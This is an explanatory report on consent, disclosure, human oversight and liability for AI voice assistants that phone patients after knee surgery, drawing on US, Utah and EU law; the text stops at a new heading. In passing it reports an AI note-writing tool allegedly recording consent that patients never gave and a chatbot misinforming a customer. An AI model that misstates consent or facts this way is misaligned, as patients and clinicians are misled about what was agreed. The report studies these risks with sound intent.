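These rules are changing quickly. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* identifies three laws that significantly affect health care among the more than twenty AI laws California enacted in autumn 2026. Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026) reports that large businesses in the state will have to disclose AI chatbots from 2027. A hospital should check the new laws before settling on a script. Nationally, Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* counts 33 health AI laws enacted in 22 states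 in 2026.

The American Medical Association lists Texas and Utah among the states with laws on AI in clinical care. In Texas, health care providers must disclose their use of AI by the day they first provide the service, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency, so a form at admission may be enough. Texas doctors who use AI to help with diagnosis must also tell patients and review the records the AI creates. Utah requires licensed professionals to disclose generative AI at the start of a high-risk conversation, such as one that collects health information and gives personal medical advice. In other dealings with consumers, Utah businesses must answer truthfully when someone clearly asks whether they are talking to an AI.

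The EU's AI Act puts the duty to disclose on the company that WHO calls the provider. Since 2 August 2026, the provider has had to design the assistant so that people learn they are dealing with an AI no later than their first interaction, unless this is obvious. A provider would struggle to argue that a human-sounding voice on the phone is obviously an AI. A company that serves several states or countries can avoid most of the differences between their rules by having every assistant identify itself as an AI at the start and end of every call.

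### Agreeing to be called

The World Medical Association asks for "meaningful consent for AI use", which could include consent to the call, but telephone law sets the detailed rules. In the United States, the Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as artificial. An assistant therefore generally needs a person's prior express consent to call their mobile phone, except in an emergency.

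The FCC considers a patient who gives a hospital her number to have consented to calls about her health care, within the scope of what she agreed to. This consent is weak because she may have written the number on an admission form without expecting software to call it. A court may also reject it, since the Supreme Court held in 2025 that federal trial courts need not follow the FCC's reading of the Act. People can claim $500 or more for each unlawful call, so it is safer for the hospital to ask her to agree to the software's calls before she goes home.

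FCC rules also require an artificial voice to say at the start who is responsible for the call, and to give a phone number. People may withdraw consent in any reasonable way, so the assistant has to recognise requests such as "please don't ring me again" and pass them to the software that schedules its calls. European rules on automated calls mainly restrict marketing. They usually don't cover follow-up calls, but they might cover one that also advertises private physiotherapy.

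### Agreeing to be recorded

American federal law lets someone record a call if one party consents. California and around ten other states generally require everyone in a private conversation to consent to being recorded, which would include a daughter listening on speakerphone. In Germany, secretly recording a private conversation is a crime. A hospital that saves no audio may still need permission, since speech recognition captures the patient's words as she speaks.

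The notice that a call "may be recorded" doesn't mention that another company is listening. In 2025, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit over Google's call-centre software to proceed, reasoning that Google could count as an outside listener if it was capable of using the calls for its own purposes. MedCity News' *Artificial Intelligence Coverage* reported in November 2026 on several lawsuits over patients' recorded conversations and who else receives them.

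One such case was filed in 2025 against the San Diego hospital group Sharp HealthCare over software that writes notes during consultations. The plaintiffs allege that the notes said patients had consented to the recording when they had not. A model trained on thousands of medical notes could easily produce a statement of consent, because it is standard wording. Hospitals should therefore store the patient's own answer and never rely on an LLM's summary as evidence of consent.

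If a patient refuses to be recorded, the hospital can still use the voice assistant without saving the audio, provided she accepts that software has to process her speech. If she doesn't accept that, a nurse should call her instead.

### Agreeing to the use of data

HIPAA lets a hospital use a patient's information for her treatment without asking for consent, but it requires a signed authorisation for most marketing, so a spoken "yes" to the assistant would usually not be enough. The World Medical Association wants separate consent for secondary uses, and Liu and Liu want controls that let people accept one use of their data and refuse another. A hospital that wants to train models on its calls should ask about that separately, on paper or online, because a patient who wants to talk about her wound five days after surgery can't be expected to consider the request carefully on the phone.

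### Agreeing to care in which an AI takes part

The disclosure laws in California, Texas and Utah require hospitals to inform patients but not to get their agreement. Whether hospitals should also ask for agreement depends partly on the older law of informed consent. Mello, Char and Xu (2025) explain in *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* that doctors must disclose whatever would matter to a reasonable patient's decision to accept a service. Doctors don't usually mention software that reads electrocardiograms, even though it affects treatment. But the surveys they cite suggest that AI would matter to many people, as 60% of American adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on it.

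More recent figures are similar. In a Pew survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 72% called it extremely or very important that providers tell them about AI (Kikuchi, 2026, *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare*). In the same survey, 53% felt they had little or no say over its use (Mukherjee, 2026, *Most Americans want providers to disclose AI use*).

Only 16% of respondents said that providers had used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. *Disclosure Without Control* (Ashoo, 2026) contrasts this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of doctors used AI in their practices, but notes that the 81% includes doctors who weren't sure which uses applied to them. Even so, many patients evidently can't tell unless someone tells them. These surveys record what people say they want, not how many would refuse the care.

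Hospitals still disagree over what to disclose. In September 2026, Becker's Hospital Review put the question to a hospital group's chief health information officer, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist at a federal research agency, in a debate that Bruce (2026) presented in *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?*

Joshua Hatherley, a bioethicist at the University of Copenhagen, argues against a general duty to disclose AI use. In AITEC Podcast's *When Your Doctor Uses AI—Should They Tell You?*, he critiques four common arguments for such a duty, which appeal to the risks of AI, patients' rights, what patients consider important, and autonomy. He also worries that compulsory disclosure could help hospitals and companies escape blame by pointing out that the patient knew.

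Hatherley's argument concerns tools that clinicians use for diagnosis and planning. It gives much less support to concealing that an assistant talking directly to a patient is an AI, because she would be misled about who she was talking to. His worry about blame does apply to phone calls, since telling the knee-replacement patient that she is talking to an AI doesn't excuse missing her clot.

Others would make the duty depend on what the AI does. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, a 2026 note in the *Michigan Law Review*, would require disclosure once AI is no longer just a background tool and takes a meaningful part in medical judgement. It would not give the patient a veto or a right to care by humans alone. An article by Kusterbeck describes a stricter proposal, in which hospitals would ask for formal consent when a tool makes decisions by itself or would significantly change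 the care plan. They would also consider the clinical risk. A reminder service would need little more than a notice under that scheme. The knee-replacement assistant decides alone during the call whether to fetch a nurse, and a mistake could be fatal, so the hospital should ask for consent in advance.

European law may also require patients to agree. The GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. When such a decision uses health data, the organisation needs the person's explicit consent or a law that allows the decision in the public interest. If nobody reviews the calls that the assistant marks as routine, a patient could argue that software alone decided she didn't need a nurse. That argument might still succeed if a nurse briefly approves each call but never disagrees with the assistant.

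### Is "consent for governance" consent?

Under the World Medical Association's "consent for governance", patients who can't fully understand the technology "place justified trust" in the people and institutions responsible for it.

Consent usually requires that the patient is told what will happen, understands enough to decide, is free to refuse and expresses agreement. She can consent with only a limited understanding of the technology. A patient who agrees to an anaesthetic may not know how the drug works, but she knows that she will be unconscious, that there are risks and that someone will watch over her. Similarly, the knee-replacement patient could agree to talk to the assistant knowing that it is software, that it can mishear her and that a nurse acts on its warnings. She can leave the testing of the LLM to the hospital.

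Patients have not consented to a voice assistant's calls if nobody has asked them. Suppose a hospital committee approves the assistant, and it starts phoning every patient because the committee assumes they trust the hospital. The committee's approval is not the patients' consent, and they may not know they can refuse. The association's wording does not rule this out, because it describes what patients trust without saying that anyone must ask them.

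A hospital can't assume that patients trust it to use AI responsibly. Mello and colleagues cite a survey in which only a third of American adults trusted health systems to do so. To justify that trust, a hospital could publish the voice assistant's test results, including the failures, and name the person responsible for the assistant.

Bioethics Today's *AI, Informed Consent, and Fallacious Reasoning* disputes a related argument, that patients consent implicitly once AI has become standard practice. It objects that hospitals established the practice largely through unethical uses of AI. If they made AI routine without asking anyone, its routine use can't show that patients agreed. The same objection applies to consent for governance when a hospital treats its own approval as the patient's. Consent for governance is useful for deciding how much to explain to patients, but it can't determine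 whether to ask them.

The association gives patients a right to refuse AI only "where feasible". Nurses have often been making these calls before a hospital buys an assistant, so the hospital can hardly claim that a call from a person is impossible. It could make refusal impossible later by cutting those nurses' jobs, which is a reason to decide before launch what patients who refuse will be offered instead.

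The association's fallback of using anonymous data may protect patients who worry about privacy, but it doesn't help those who don't want a machine to judge their symptoms. Patients must also be able to refuse the assistant without having to wait longer for care. If the assistant calls on day five and the nurse can't call until day twelve, a patient who refuses the assistant waits an extra week, during which a clot could go unnoticed.

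### Does disclosure put people off?

Some of the most relevant evidence on telling people they are talking to a machine comes from loan sales. Luo, Tong, Fang and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company to sales calls from human workers or a voice chatbot (*Machines vs. Humans*, 2019). When the chatbot didn't identify itself, it sold as much as skilled workers. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, sales fell by almost 80%. Customers who knew it was a machine thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

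A patient who has just had surgery has more reason to stay on the line than someone hearing a sales pitch, so the effect on follow-up calls may be much smaller. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people identical medical advice with different labels. When people believed AI was involved, they found the advice less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it. Cavalier and colleagues (2025) found a milder effect among patients who read replies to medical messages. The patients slightly preferred AI drafts to human ones, but were a little less satisfied when told that AI had written them. Both health studies used text, and neither measured whether real patients declined follow-up care.

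Lower uptake wouldn't justify hiding the AI from patients, because disclosure is meant to let them decline, and some of those who hang up are doing that. But others may lose their only check after surgery, so the hospital should count how many calls end just after the disclosure and have a nurse ring those patients.

UC San Diego Health chose to disclose its use of AI even in written replies that doctors had reviewed, which Assembly Bill 3030 would exempt. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Should health systems disclose when they’re using AI?*, its committee worried that disclosure would alarm patients, but decided that they might notice the unfamiliar style anyway. In its notice, the health system tells patients that software generated part of the message and names the doctor who reviewed and edited it, a reassurance that a phone assistant can't offer.

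### What changes when the notice is spoken

A patient hears a spoken notice only once and can't skim it. At 150 words a minute, a 2,000-word privacy notice would take more than 13 minutes to read aloud. The start of a call has room for only a few facts, so the hospital has to explain the rest before the call.

Patients seem to prefer early notice. In *Patient perspective on AI scribes* (Baum, 2026), people strongly favoured it for software that takes notes during appointments; 57% wanted to hear about the software face to face, while 45% accepted email. For the knee-replacement assistant, a nurse could explain the call before the patient goes home, play her a few seconds of the voice and write down whether she agrees. The assistant would still identify itself when it rang, since she may have forgotten.

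Short notices can also mislead. One of Baum's sample scripts tells patients that the tool "only records medical details we discuss". This is inaccurate if the tool captures the whole conversation, because it will also record a remark about a neighbour's divorce, even if the finished note leaves it out. The notice could instead read "We record the whole call", which is accurate and just as short.

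A patient may miss or forget the words "AI assistant" at the start of a call and mistake a human-sounding voice for a person. Suppliers sometimes add hesitations or breathing to make a voice more natural, which makes this mistake more likely. "Virtual assistant" is also a poor label, because some virtual assistants are people who work remotely. If the patient asks "Are you real?", the assistant should say plainly that it is a computer. It should say so again whenever someone new takes the phone.

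### Patients who can't consent alone, and other people on the call

The World Medical Association says that AI must not disadvantage patients with reduced capacity to make decisions, and asks for consent procedures tailored to them. It also warns against excluding vulnerable groups from fair access to care. A hospital therefore can't solve the consent problem by leaving everyone with dementia off the call list and calling nobody in their place.

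A diagnosis of dementia doesn't by itself mean that someone can't consent. In England and Wales, the law presumes that an adult has capacity unless someone shows otherwise. The test is whether the person can understand the relevant information, retain it long enough to decide, weigh it and communicate a choice. Someone with mild dementia may well be able to consent to a phone call from a voice assistant, but she may forget halfway through that the speaker is a machine, so the assistant would need to remind her.

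Consent given before an operation can also become unreliable afterwards, because painkillers or an infection can confuse a patient who was clear-headed when she signed the form. An assistant isn't qualified to assess capacity, but it can detect signs of confusion, such as not knowing where she is or repeatedly contradicting herself. New confusion after surgery is itself a warning sign, so the assistant should transfer the call to a nurse rather than ask for consent again.

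A hospital that uses the assistant after knee replacements might also use it after children's tonsil operations. A parent would usually consent, though in some places older children can consent for themselves. In England, for example, a child under 16 can agree to treatment if she understands it well enough. Even when a parent consents, the child should still be told in simple words that the voice is a computer. Liu and Liu warn that adolescents are especially likely to become attached to a system that sounds caring.

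A carer who answers the phone can consent to having her own voice recorded, but she can't automatically consent for the patient. HIPAA lets a hospital share relevant information with relatives involved in a patient's care if the patient agrees or doesn't object. Before discharge, the hospital should ask the patient whom it may talk to and record the name. If the patient lacks capacity, the hospital needs to know who has legal authority to decide for them. Even an authorised carer shouldn't always speak for the patient, because the patient may want to report something the carer would rather hide, such as missed medicines or rough treatment.

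An interpreter is also recorded, so they must hear the same notice. They should translate the disclosure, including the offer of a nurse, as well as the medical questions. American rules under the Affordable Care Act generally forbid hospitals to rely on a child to interpret except in an emergency. They also require a qualified human translator to check machine translations of critical text. If the assistant speaks the patient's language, the hospital can have a translator check its fixed opening, but not the sentences the LLM composes during the call.

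### An opening script for the knee-replacement call

This script assumes that a nurse explained the call before the patient left hospital, and that the software saves no audio until she agrees.

| What the assistant says | Duty it meets | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello, this is an AI assistant, not a person, calling from City Hospital." | Disclosure of AI; naming the caller | If a relative answered, the patient hasn't heard it |
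| "May I speak to Maria Lopez?" | Reaching the right person without revealing her condition | Whether she agreed to the call, which the hospital must settle beforehand |
| "We'd like to record this call so we can check for mistakes. Is that all right?" | Consent to recording | Which companies receive her words; anyone else in the room |
| "Please tell me your date of birth." | Checking identity | Whether she is well enough to decide |
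| "I'll ask how you're recovering, and a nurse will read your answers today." | Explaining the roles of the AI and the nurse | The assistant's known errors |
| "You can ask for a nurse to call you instead." | The right to refuse AI | How soon the nurse will call |
| "Shall we go on?" | Agreement to take part | Any use of her data beyond her care |

The seven lines total 69 words and take less than half a minute to say, not counting her replies. They leave out the assistant's weaknesses, although the World Medical Association says patients must know about an AI system's limitations and potential for error. The nurse's explanation and a leaflet should cover those and name the companies involved.

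The promise about the nurse has to match how the service works. If she reads only the calls the assistant flags, the promise is false, and the patient has agreed to an arrangement that doesn't exist. An honest version would be "I'll alert a nurse if your answers suggest a problem."

At the end, the assistant says, "You've been talking to an AI assistant. To reach a person, call 555-0100." This provides California's closing disclaimer and the phone number that the FCC requires, unless the patient hangs up first. Giving the number in the opening as well would ensure that those patients hear it, but would make the opening a few seconds longer.

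An emergency takes priority over the script, as it does over the identity check. This is a good reason to tell the patient in the first line that she is talking to an AI, because she will have heard it even if she replies "I can't breathe". When the nurse is ready, the assistant can say "I'm an AI, and I'm now putting you through to a nurse, who is a person."

The hospital can test whether the script works by phoning a sample of patients the next day and asking who called them, whether the call was recorded and what they could have done if they had preferred a nurse. If many of them think a person from the ward called, the hospital hasn't informed its patients, even though the script included the required disclosure.

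## What human oversight is expected, and who answers for harm?

A voice assistant often begins its answer within half a second, so nobody can approve it before the patient hears it. People can still control the service at other points, as the table shows for the knee-replacement calls.

| Form of oversight | What a person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A surgeon approves the questions, the red flags and the fixed emergency messages | Nobody can approve sentences the LLM has yet to compose |
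| Live monitoring | A nurse follows calls on a screen and can break in | She can attend closely to only a few at once |
| Escalation | A nurse takes over calls that the assistant passes to her | The assistant has to recognise the problem |
| Review afterwards | A clinician checks finished calls | The patient may already have come to harm |
| Power to stop | A named manager switches the service off | The manager has to know there is a reason to |

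Live monitoring gives the most control, but a nurse who listens to all of every call spends about as much time as she would making the calls herself. Escalation takes much less of her time, but it doesn't help a patient whose red flag the assistant missed, so someone also has to check calls that the assistant marked as routine.

### Should a doctor approve every decision?

Taken literally, the physician-in-the-loop rule would stop an assistant from discussing symptoms at all, because every question or reassurance it gives is an AI output that may affect care. But the World Medical Association also accepts that AI may work independently "in specific, well-defined tasks" if people remain accountable. It gives no examples of these tasks and does not explain how this exception fits with the rule.

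One workable reading is that the assistant may hold the conversation alone while a physician reviews its conclusions. The physician would also have to review the calls it marks as routine, because no nurse will phone those patients.

A single surgical service could have a surgeon read every call summary. A hospital that performs 1,000 knee replacements a year and phones each patient three times would produce 3,000 summaries. Reading them at a minute each would take a surgeon 50 hours a year. A company handling a million clinical calls a month would need more than 100 full-time doctors to do the same.

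In June 2026, the American Medical Association's delegates adopted a policy that AI should assist doctors and not make decisions autonomously, according to the association's *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*. Much of the policy concerns insurers that use AI to refuse payment, but the part on patient care grew out of a Texan proposal. According to the Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*, the terms include that AI tools work within a physician-led team and "at the direction of the treating physician". A surgeon could arguably meet that condition by ordering a voice assistant's calls and approving the protocol, without reading each result. The policy commits the American Medical Association to lobby for laws with these requirements but doesn't bind hospitals.

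The best argument for a doctor's review is that a protocol covers only the problems its writers thought of. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made this argument about software that renews prescriptions, warning that patients who keep getting refills without reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A surgeon reading three summaries in a row might likewise notice that a patient's pain has stopped improving and suspect an infection, even though none of the patient's answers triggered an alert.

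### The case for letting software act alone

The argument against compulsory review is mostly about access. If every call has to wait for a surgeon, a hospital short of surgeons will call fewer patients. Luis Wenus runs Nolla Health, whose app prescribes acne treatment. He says in Sunil (2026), *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, that AI will matter most when it helps people get care they would otherwise go without.

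The Cicero Institute, an American policy group, has written a model law on this basis. *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), from the newsletter Nonalgorithmic, describes how a state would license companies to diagnose, treat and triage patients with AI that needs no human supervision in each case. A company would hold a provisional licence for two years and get a full one once its system performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider".

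Comparing software with people is fair and more useful than asking whether the software ever fails. The weak part of the proposal is that a company's first licence, a provisional one, is granted automatically on its own sworn statement if the state doesn't decide within 90 days. An understaffed office could therefore let an untested system reach patients. Legislators in Idaho and Iowa introduced earlier versions in 2026, and neither passed.

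Draft legislation published by Utah's AI office on 24 November would instead let some clinical AI act without a clinician first reviewing the case. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) explains that the draft sorts clinical AI by what it does before a clinician decides, much as the FDA's proposed grid ranks functions by independence. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed professional decides. A directive system acts before a clinician looks at the case, but must follow an approved protocol. An integrated autonomous system can diagnose patients, treat them or write prescriptions with no "meaningful review". Companies could run directive and autonomous systems only under a temporary agreement with the state.

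The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed professional evaluating the particular output for the particular patient before it reaches her, with authority to change or reject it. Five practices would not count:

- reviewing some outputs but not others;
- reviewing an output that the patient has already received;
- checking nothing more than whether the software worked or someone filled in the form;
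- treating a clinician's silence as approval;
- overloading the reviewer, or leaving her without the time or information to judge each case.

If a nurse reads every knee-replacement patient's answers and decides what to do, the assistant is probably assistive under this draft. If the nurse sees only the flagged calls, the assistant's handling of the others stands unless somebody intervenes, and the hospital might need an agreement with the state. The hospital would almost certainly need one if the assistant tells a patient that her swelling is normal.

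### How Utah loosens review in stages

Utah already runs pilots under such agreements, in which the state relaxes a rule for one company for up to a year at a time. Nolla's app scans an adult's face, asks about medical history and prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne. It doesn't hold phone calls, but its agreement has a published plan for reducing human review. Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives the stages:

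1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect.

To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with the doctors, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* adds that the app must not have missed any "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that requires it to block the patient or refer her to a doctor. Nolla must report a serious adverse event within 24 hours, and the app then returns to full review.

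Nolla announced the pilot in October, and results are not yet available. A few results are available from an older pilot with Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions. After about three months, the office reported in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had heard of no serious safety incidents. When the software and the doctors disagreed, Doctronic rated the risk as "minor-to-moderate" or lower. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to mislead the system. The office had no robust evidence of benefit.

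In *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, State of Utah officials said that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other, and that the software tended to be overcautious. But Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reported in November that a practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request. The pilot therefore provides no evidence yet about what happens when review loosens.

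Utah also tightened one of Doctronic's conditions. At first, the company could ask to move on after 250 prescriptions in total, but now it needs 250 in each group of medicines, because success with one kind of drug is weak evidence of success with another. A hospital could likewise count its evidence separately for clots, infections and falls.

The knee-replacement assistant would be harder for Utah to authorise than an acne app. The state has so far excluded emergency care and unstable patients from its pilots, and a patient five days after surgery can become unstable overnight. But it has authorised the company Expect Fitness to use AI to screen symptoms and deliver physical therapy exercises.

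### What a sample of calls can detect

Suppose the assistant makes 1,000 calls a month and a clinician reviews a random 100 of them. If the assistant fails to offer a nurse in 5% of calls, the sample will almost certainly include at least one such call, since the chance of it including none is about 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%.

Now suppose the assistant misses one red flag a month. The sample has only a 10% chance of including that call. Over a year with 12 such misses, the chance that the reviewer hears at least one of them is

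1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72.

The hospital therefore has more than a one-in-four chance of finding no misses in a full year of samples, even though 12 patients who needed help didn't get it. If the reviewer notices only four in five of the misses she hears, her chance of finding one during the year falls to 63%. A monthly review may also come weeks after the call, too late to help the patient who had the clot, though it can still help future patients.

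Choosing some calls deliberately is a better way to find rare failures than relying on random selection alone. The reviewer could listen to every call that ended abruptly and every routine call in which the patient mentioned her breath, chest or calf. Someone should still review random calls, because a targeted search finds only the faults that people thought to look for.

Nolla's thresholds have similar limits. As with clean test records, finding no serious events among 100 patients is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and finding none among 500 is compatible with a rate of up to 0.6%. Those rates may be tolerable for acne creams, which rarely do serious harm, but not for missed clots. The 95% agreement target allows five disagreements in every 100 cases and counts trivial and dangerous ones equally.

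### Does a human reviewer make the calls safer?

A reviewer improves safety only if she notices when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and it affects experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to below 50%.

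Qazi and colleagues (2025) found a smaller effect with an LLM, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive either sound advice on six written cases or advice with deliberate errors in three of them. Diagnostic scores averaged 85% with the sound advice and 73% with the flawed advice. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, so training alone does not reliably prevent the effect.

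In both experiments, the researchers planted far more errors than a good assistant would make. A nurse reviewing real calls would see fewer bad summaries, but she might also check less carefully, because weeks could pass without one.

Reviewers can also reject correct advice. Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors difficult written cases to work through, with or without GPT-4. The doctors scored 76% with it and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it. This shows that a human check can't be assumed to improve on the software. The result doesn't justify removing the nurse, because the relevant facts were already written down in these cases, unlike in a phone call.

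If the assistant misses five of every 100 red flags, a reviewer who catches 80% of those misses leaves one patient without help, while a reviewer who catches 20% leaves four. A hospital can measure a reviewer's catch rate by planting simulated calls with known red flags among the routine ones. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, with images of weapons.

It may also help if the nurse reads the patient's own words and decides how urgent the case is before she sees the assistant's classification. This takes longer, so a hospital might do it for all calls in the first few months and for a share of them afterwards. The nurse also needs the transcript, and sometimes the audio, because a summary can omit the symptom she is supposed to notice.

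### How escalation should work

Utah's agreements with companies running prescribing pilots include some useful terms on escalation. The software must hand a case to a human if the patient's condition seems to be worsening, if her identity or record doesn't match, or if any safety concern arises. Patients can also ask for a human at any time without giving a reason. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says companies must treat an escalation as the tool working correctly, and that it writes the agreements so companies gain nothing by escalating less. A hospital should check that its own contract doesn't reward the supplier for avoiding escalation, for instance with a bonus for each call completed without staff.

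The next table shows rules a hospital might set for the knee-replacement calls. The times are examples, and the hospital's clinicians would have to set their own.

| What the patient reports | What the assistant does | How soon a person responds | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breathlessness at rest, chest pain, collapse or heavy bleeding | Tells her to call an ambulance and alerts the nurse | Immediately | The ambulance advice stands |
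| Calf pain, with breathlessness on the stairs | Keeps her on the line and transfers her to a nurse | 60 seconds | Tells her to get emergency care now |
| A leaking wound or a fever | Alerts the nurse and tells the patient when to expect a call | Two hours | Alerts the on-call doctor |
| A wish to speak to a person | Transfers her or offers a time | The same day | Alerts the ward manager |

The hospital places these calls, so it can limit them to hours when a nurse is on duty. Patients will still call back at night, so the hospital needs either night cover or a message that explains how to get urgent help.

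The assistant can also transfer more calls during the day than the nurse can handle. In the earlier example, with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity, about 11% of calls reached her. If the software phones 200 patients at nine o'clock, about 22 of them may need the same nurse within minutes. The software should start new calls only as fast as the nurses can take transfers.

Transfers can fail because an extension is busy or a mobile connection drops. The assistant should stay on the line until the nurse speaks. If the line drops, it should call the patient back and, at the same time, send the nurse her number and exact words. The case should stay open after this alert until a named person records that they have spoken to the patient. If nobody can reach her, staff can try the contact she named before discharge or ask the emergency services to check on her.

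Some crises will be unrelated to the knee. Among thousands of patients in pain, with strong painkillers at home, a few will say they want to die, and the assistant must not respond by asking for a pain score. Clinicians should write its response in advance. The assistant could stay on the line, bring in a nurse or a crisis service such as the American 988 line, and ask where the patient is, because a mobile number doesn't provide an address.

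### One red flag on a Sunday

Suppose the assistant rings the knee-replacement patient on a Sunday morning. She says her calf is sore and the stairs left her short of breath. A fixed rule matches those two symptoms, so the assistant skips its remaining questions and asks whether she is breathless now, while sitting down. If she says yes, it tells her to call an ambulance.

She says no, so the assistant tells her she needs to speak to a nurse straight away and asks her to stay on the line. The nurse's phone rings and shows the patient's name, the date of her operation and her own words about the stairs. After 30 seconds without an answer, the system also rings the on-call doctor. After 60 seconds, the assistant tells the patient to get emergency care now and not to drive herself, and asks whether anyone is with her.

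The case stays open. The nurse, who was dealing with another patient, rings four minutes later to make sure help is on its way. On Monday, the manager finds that one nurse was covering two wards and suspends the assistant's Sunday calls until the rota changes. Nurses make the calls themselves in the meantime. The manager has to be able to suspend the assistant's calls without the supplier's permission.

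### Who pays when someone is harmed?

If the assistant marks that call as routine and a clot seriously injures the patient, ordinary negligence law requires her to prove that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that the failure caused her injury. This can be hard because the companies hold the logs, the reasons for an LLM's output may be unclear, and a defendant can argue that the clot would have injured her anyway.

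WHO discusses three ways to make such claims easier. With a presumption of causality, a court assumes that a defendant's fault caused the injury unless the defendant shows otherwise. Strict liability removes the need to prove fault. A no-fault fund, which some countries use for vaccine injuries, pays injured patients without a decision about who was to blame. A fund would probably pay the patient soonest, but it gives a careless supplier little reason to improve unless the supplier has to contribute more when it fails more.

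The World Medical Association wants liability to be "shared and proportional", reflecting each party's role in design, deployment and use. It also insists that the physician always has final responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. These two positions conflict when a surgeon never heard the voice assistant's call and had no realistic way to check it. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases like this, where a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure.

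Evidence from mock trials suggests that juries may be more likely to side against a clinician who misses something an AI flagged. Nonalgorithmic describes an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. With no AI in the case, 56.3% sided with the patient. When an AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% did, but only 48.8% did when they learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. A nurse who dismisses an alert may face the same reaction, so the hospital should know, and be able to prove, how often its alerts are false alarms. Real jurors hear far more evidence, so their verdicts may differ.

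Nonalgorithmic explains that Utah's draft law would give clinicians a protection that hospitals and developers would not get. A clinician who acted on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care if nothing in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. For systems that act before a clinician's review, anyone who controls the system could be sued for malpractice as a health care provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. Control includes the practical ability to disable the system, so a hospital that keeps the power to stop its assistant, as it should, might take on more liability.

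Utah's current pilots already prevent companies from using their terms to avoid liability. The state's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the app's outputs. Companies must also carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and each prescription is issued under a licensed doctor's name.

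### The European rules from December 2026

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both once she shows that they are likely. It also presumes a defect if the defendant fails to comply with an order to disclose relevant evidence.

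The supplier of the knee-replacement assistant would count as the manufacturer, and the LLM's developer could be liable too if its model was a defective component. A supplier can't avoid liability by showing that a later update under its control caused the fault. It is less clear how the starting date applies to an assistant that was already on sale and changes every few weeks.

A supplier might argue that the patient's injury came from bad information, which the directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader who followed the advice was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. An assistant's spoken advice resembles that column in some ways, but the assistant is itself software, and recognising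 red flags is part of what the software does. The supplier's argument should therefore be weaker for a missed escalation than for a wrong remark about swelling.

The directive doesn't cover a hospital's own negligence, which national law still governs. The European Commission proposed a separate law to help people prove fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025. Who is liable in the running example would therefore depend on what went wrong.

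| Cause of the missed clot | Who would probably answer for it in the EU |
|---|---|
| The LLM misread a plain statement | The supplier, and perhaps the LLM's developer, for a defective product |
| The supplier left breathlessness out of its check | The supplier, for a defective product |
| The assistant escalated, but nobody was covering the nurse's line | The hospital, for negligence |

Courts have decided few cases that resemble this one. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a small amount of compensation to a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a refund. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision binds no other court, but a hospital would be unwise to try the same defence. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims over the design of the companion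 chatbot Character.AI after her son's suicide. The parties later settled, so no jury decided whether the product was defective.

A patient's legal rights are worth less if the evidence is gone or the supplier can't pay. Under the new directive, she generally has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, but a hospital might keep audio for only three months. After a serious complication, the hospital should therefore keep the recording until the time to sue has passed, even if its own investigation ends sooner. Before signing the contract, it should also ask for proof that the supplier's insurance covers injuries caused by AI, because one large claim could bankrupt a start-up.

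## How can a developer show that an assistant complies?

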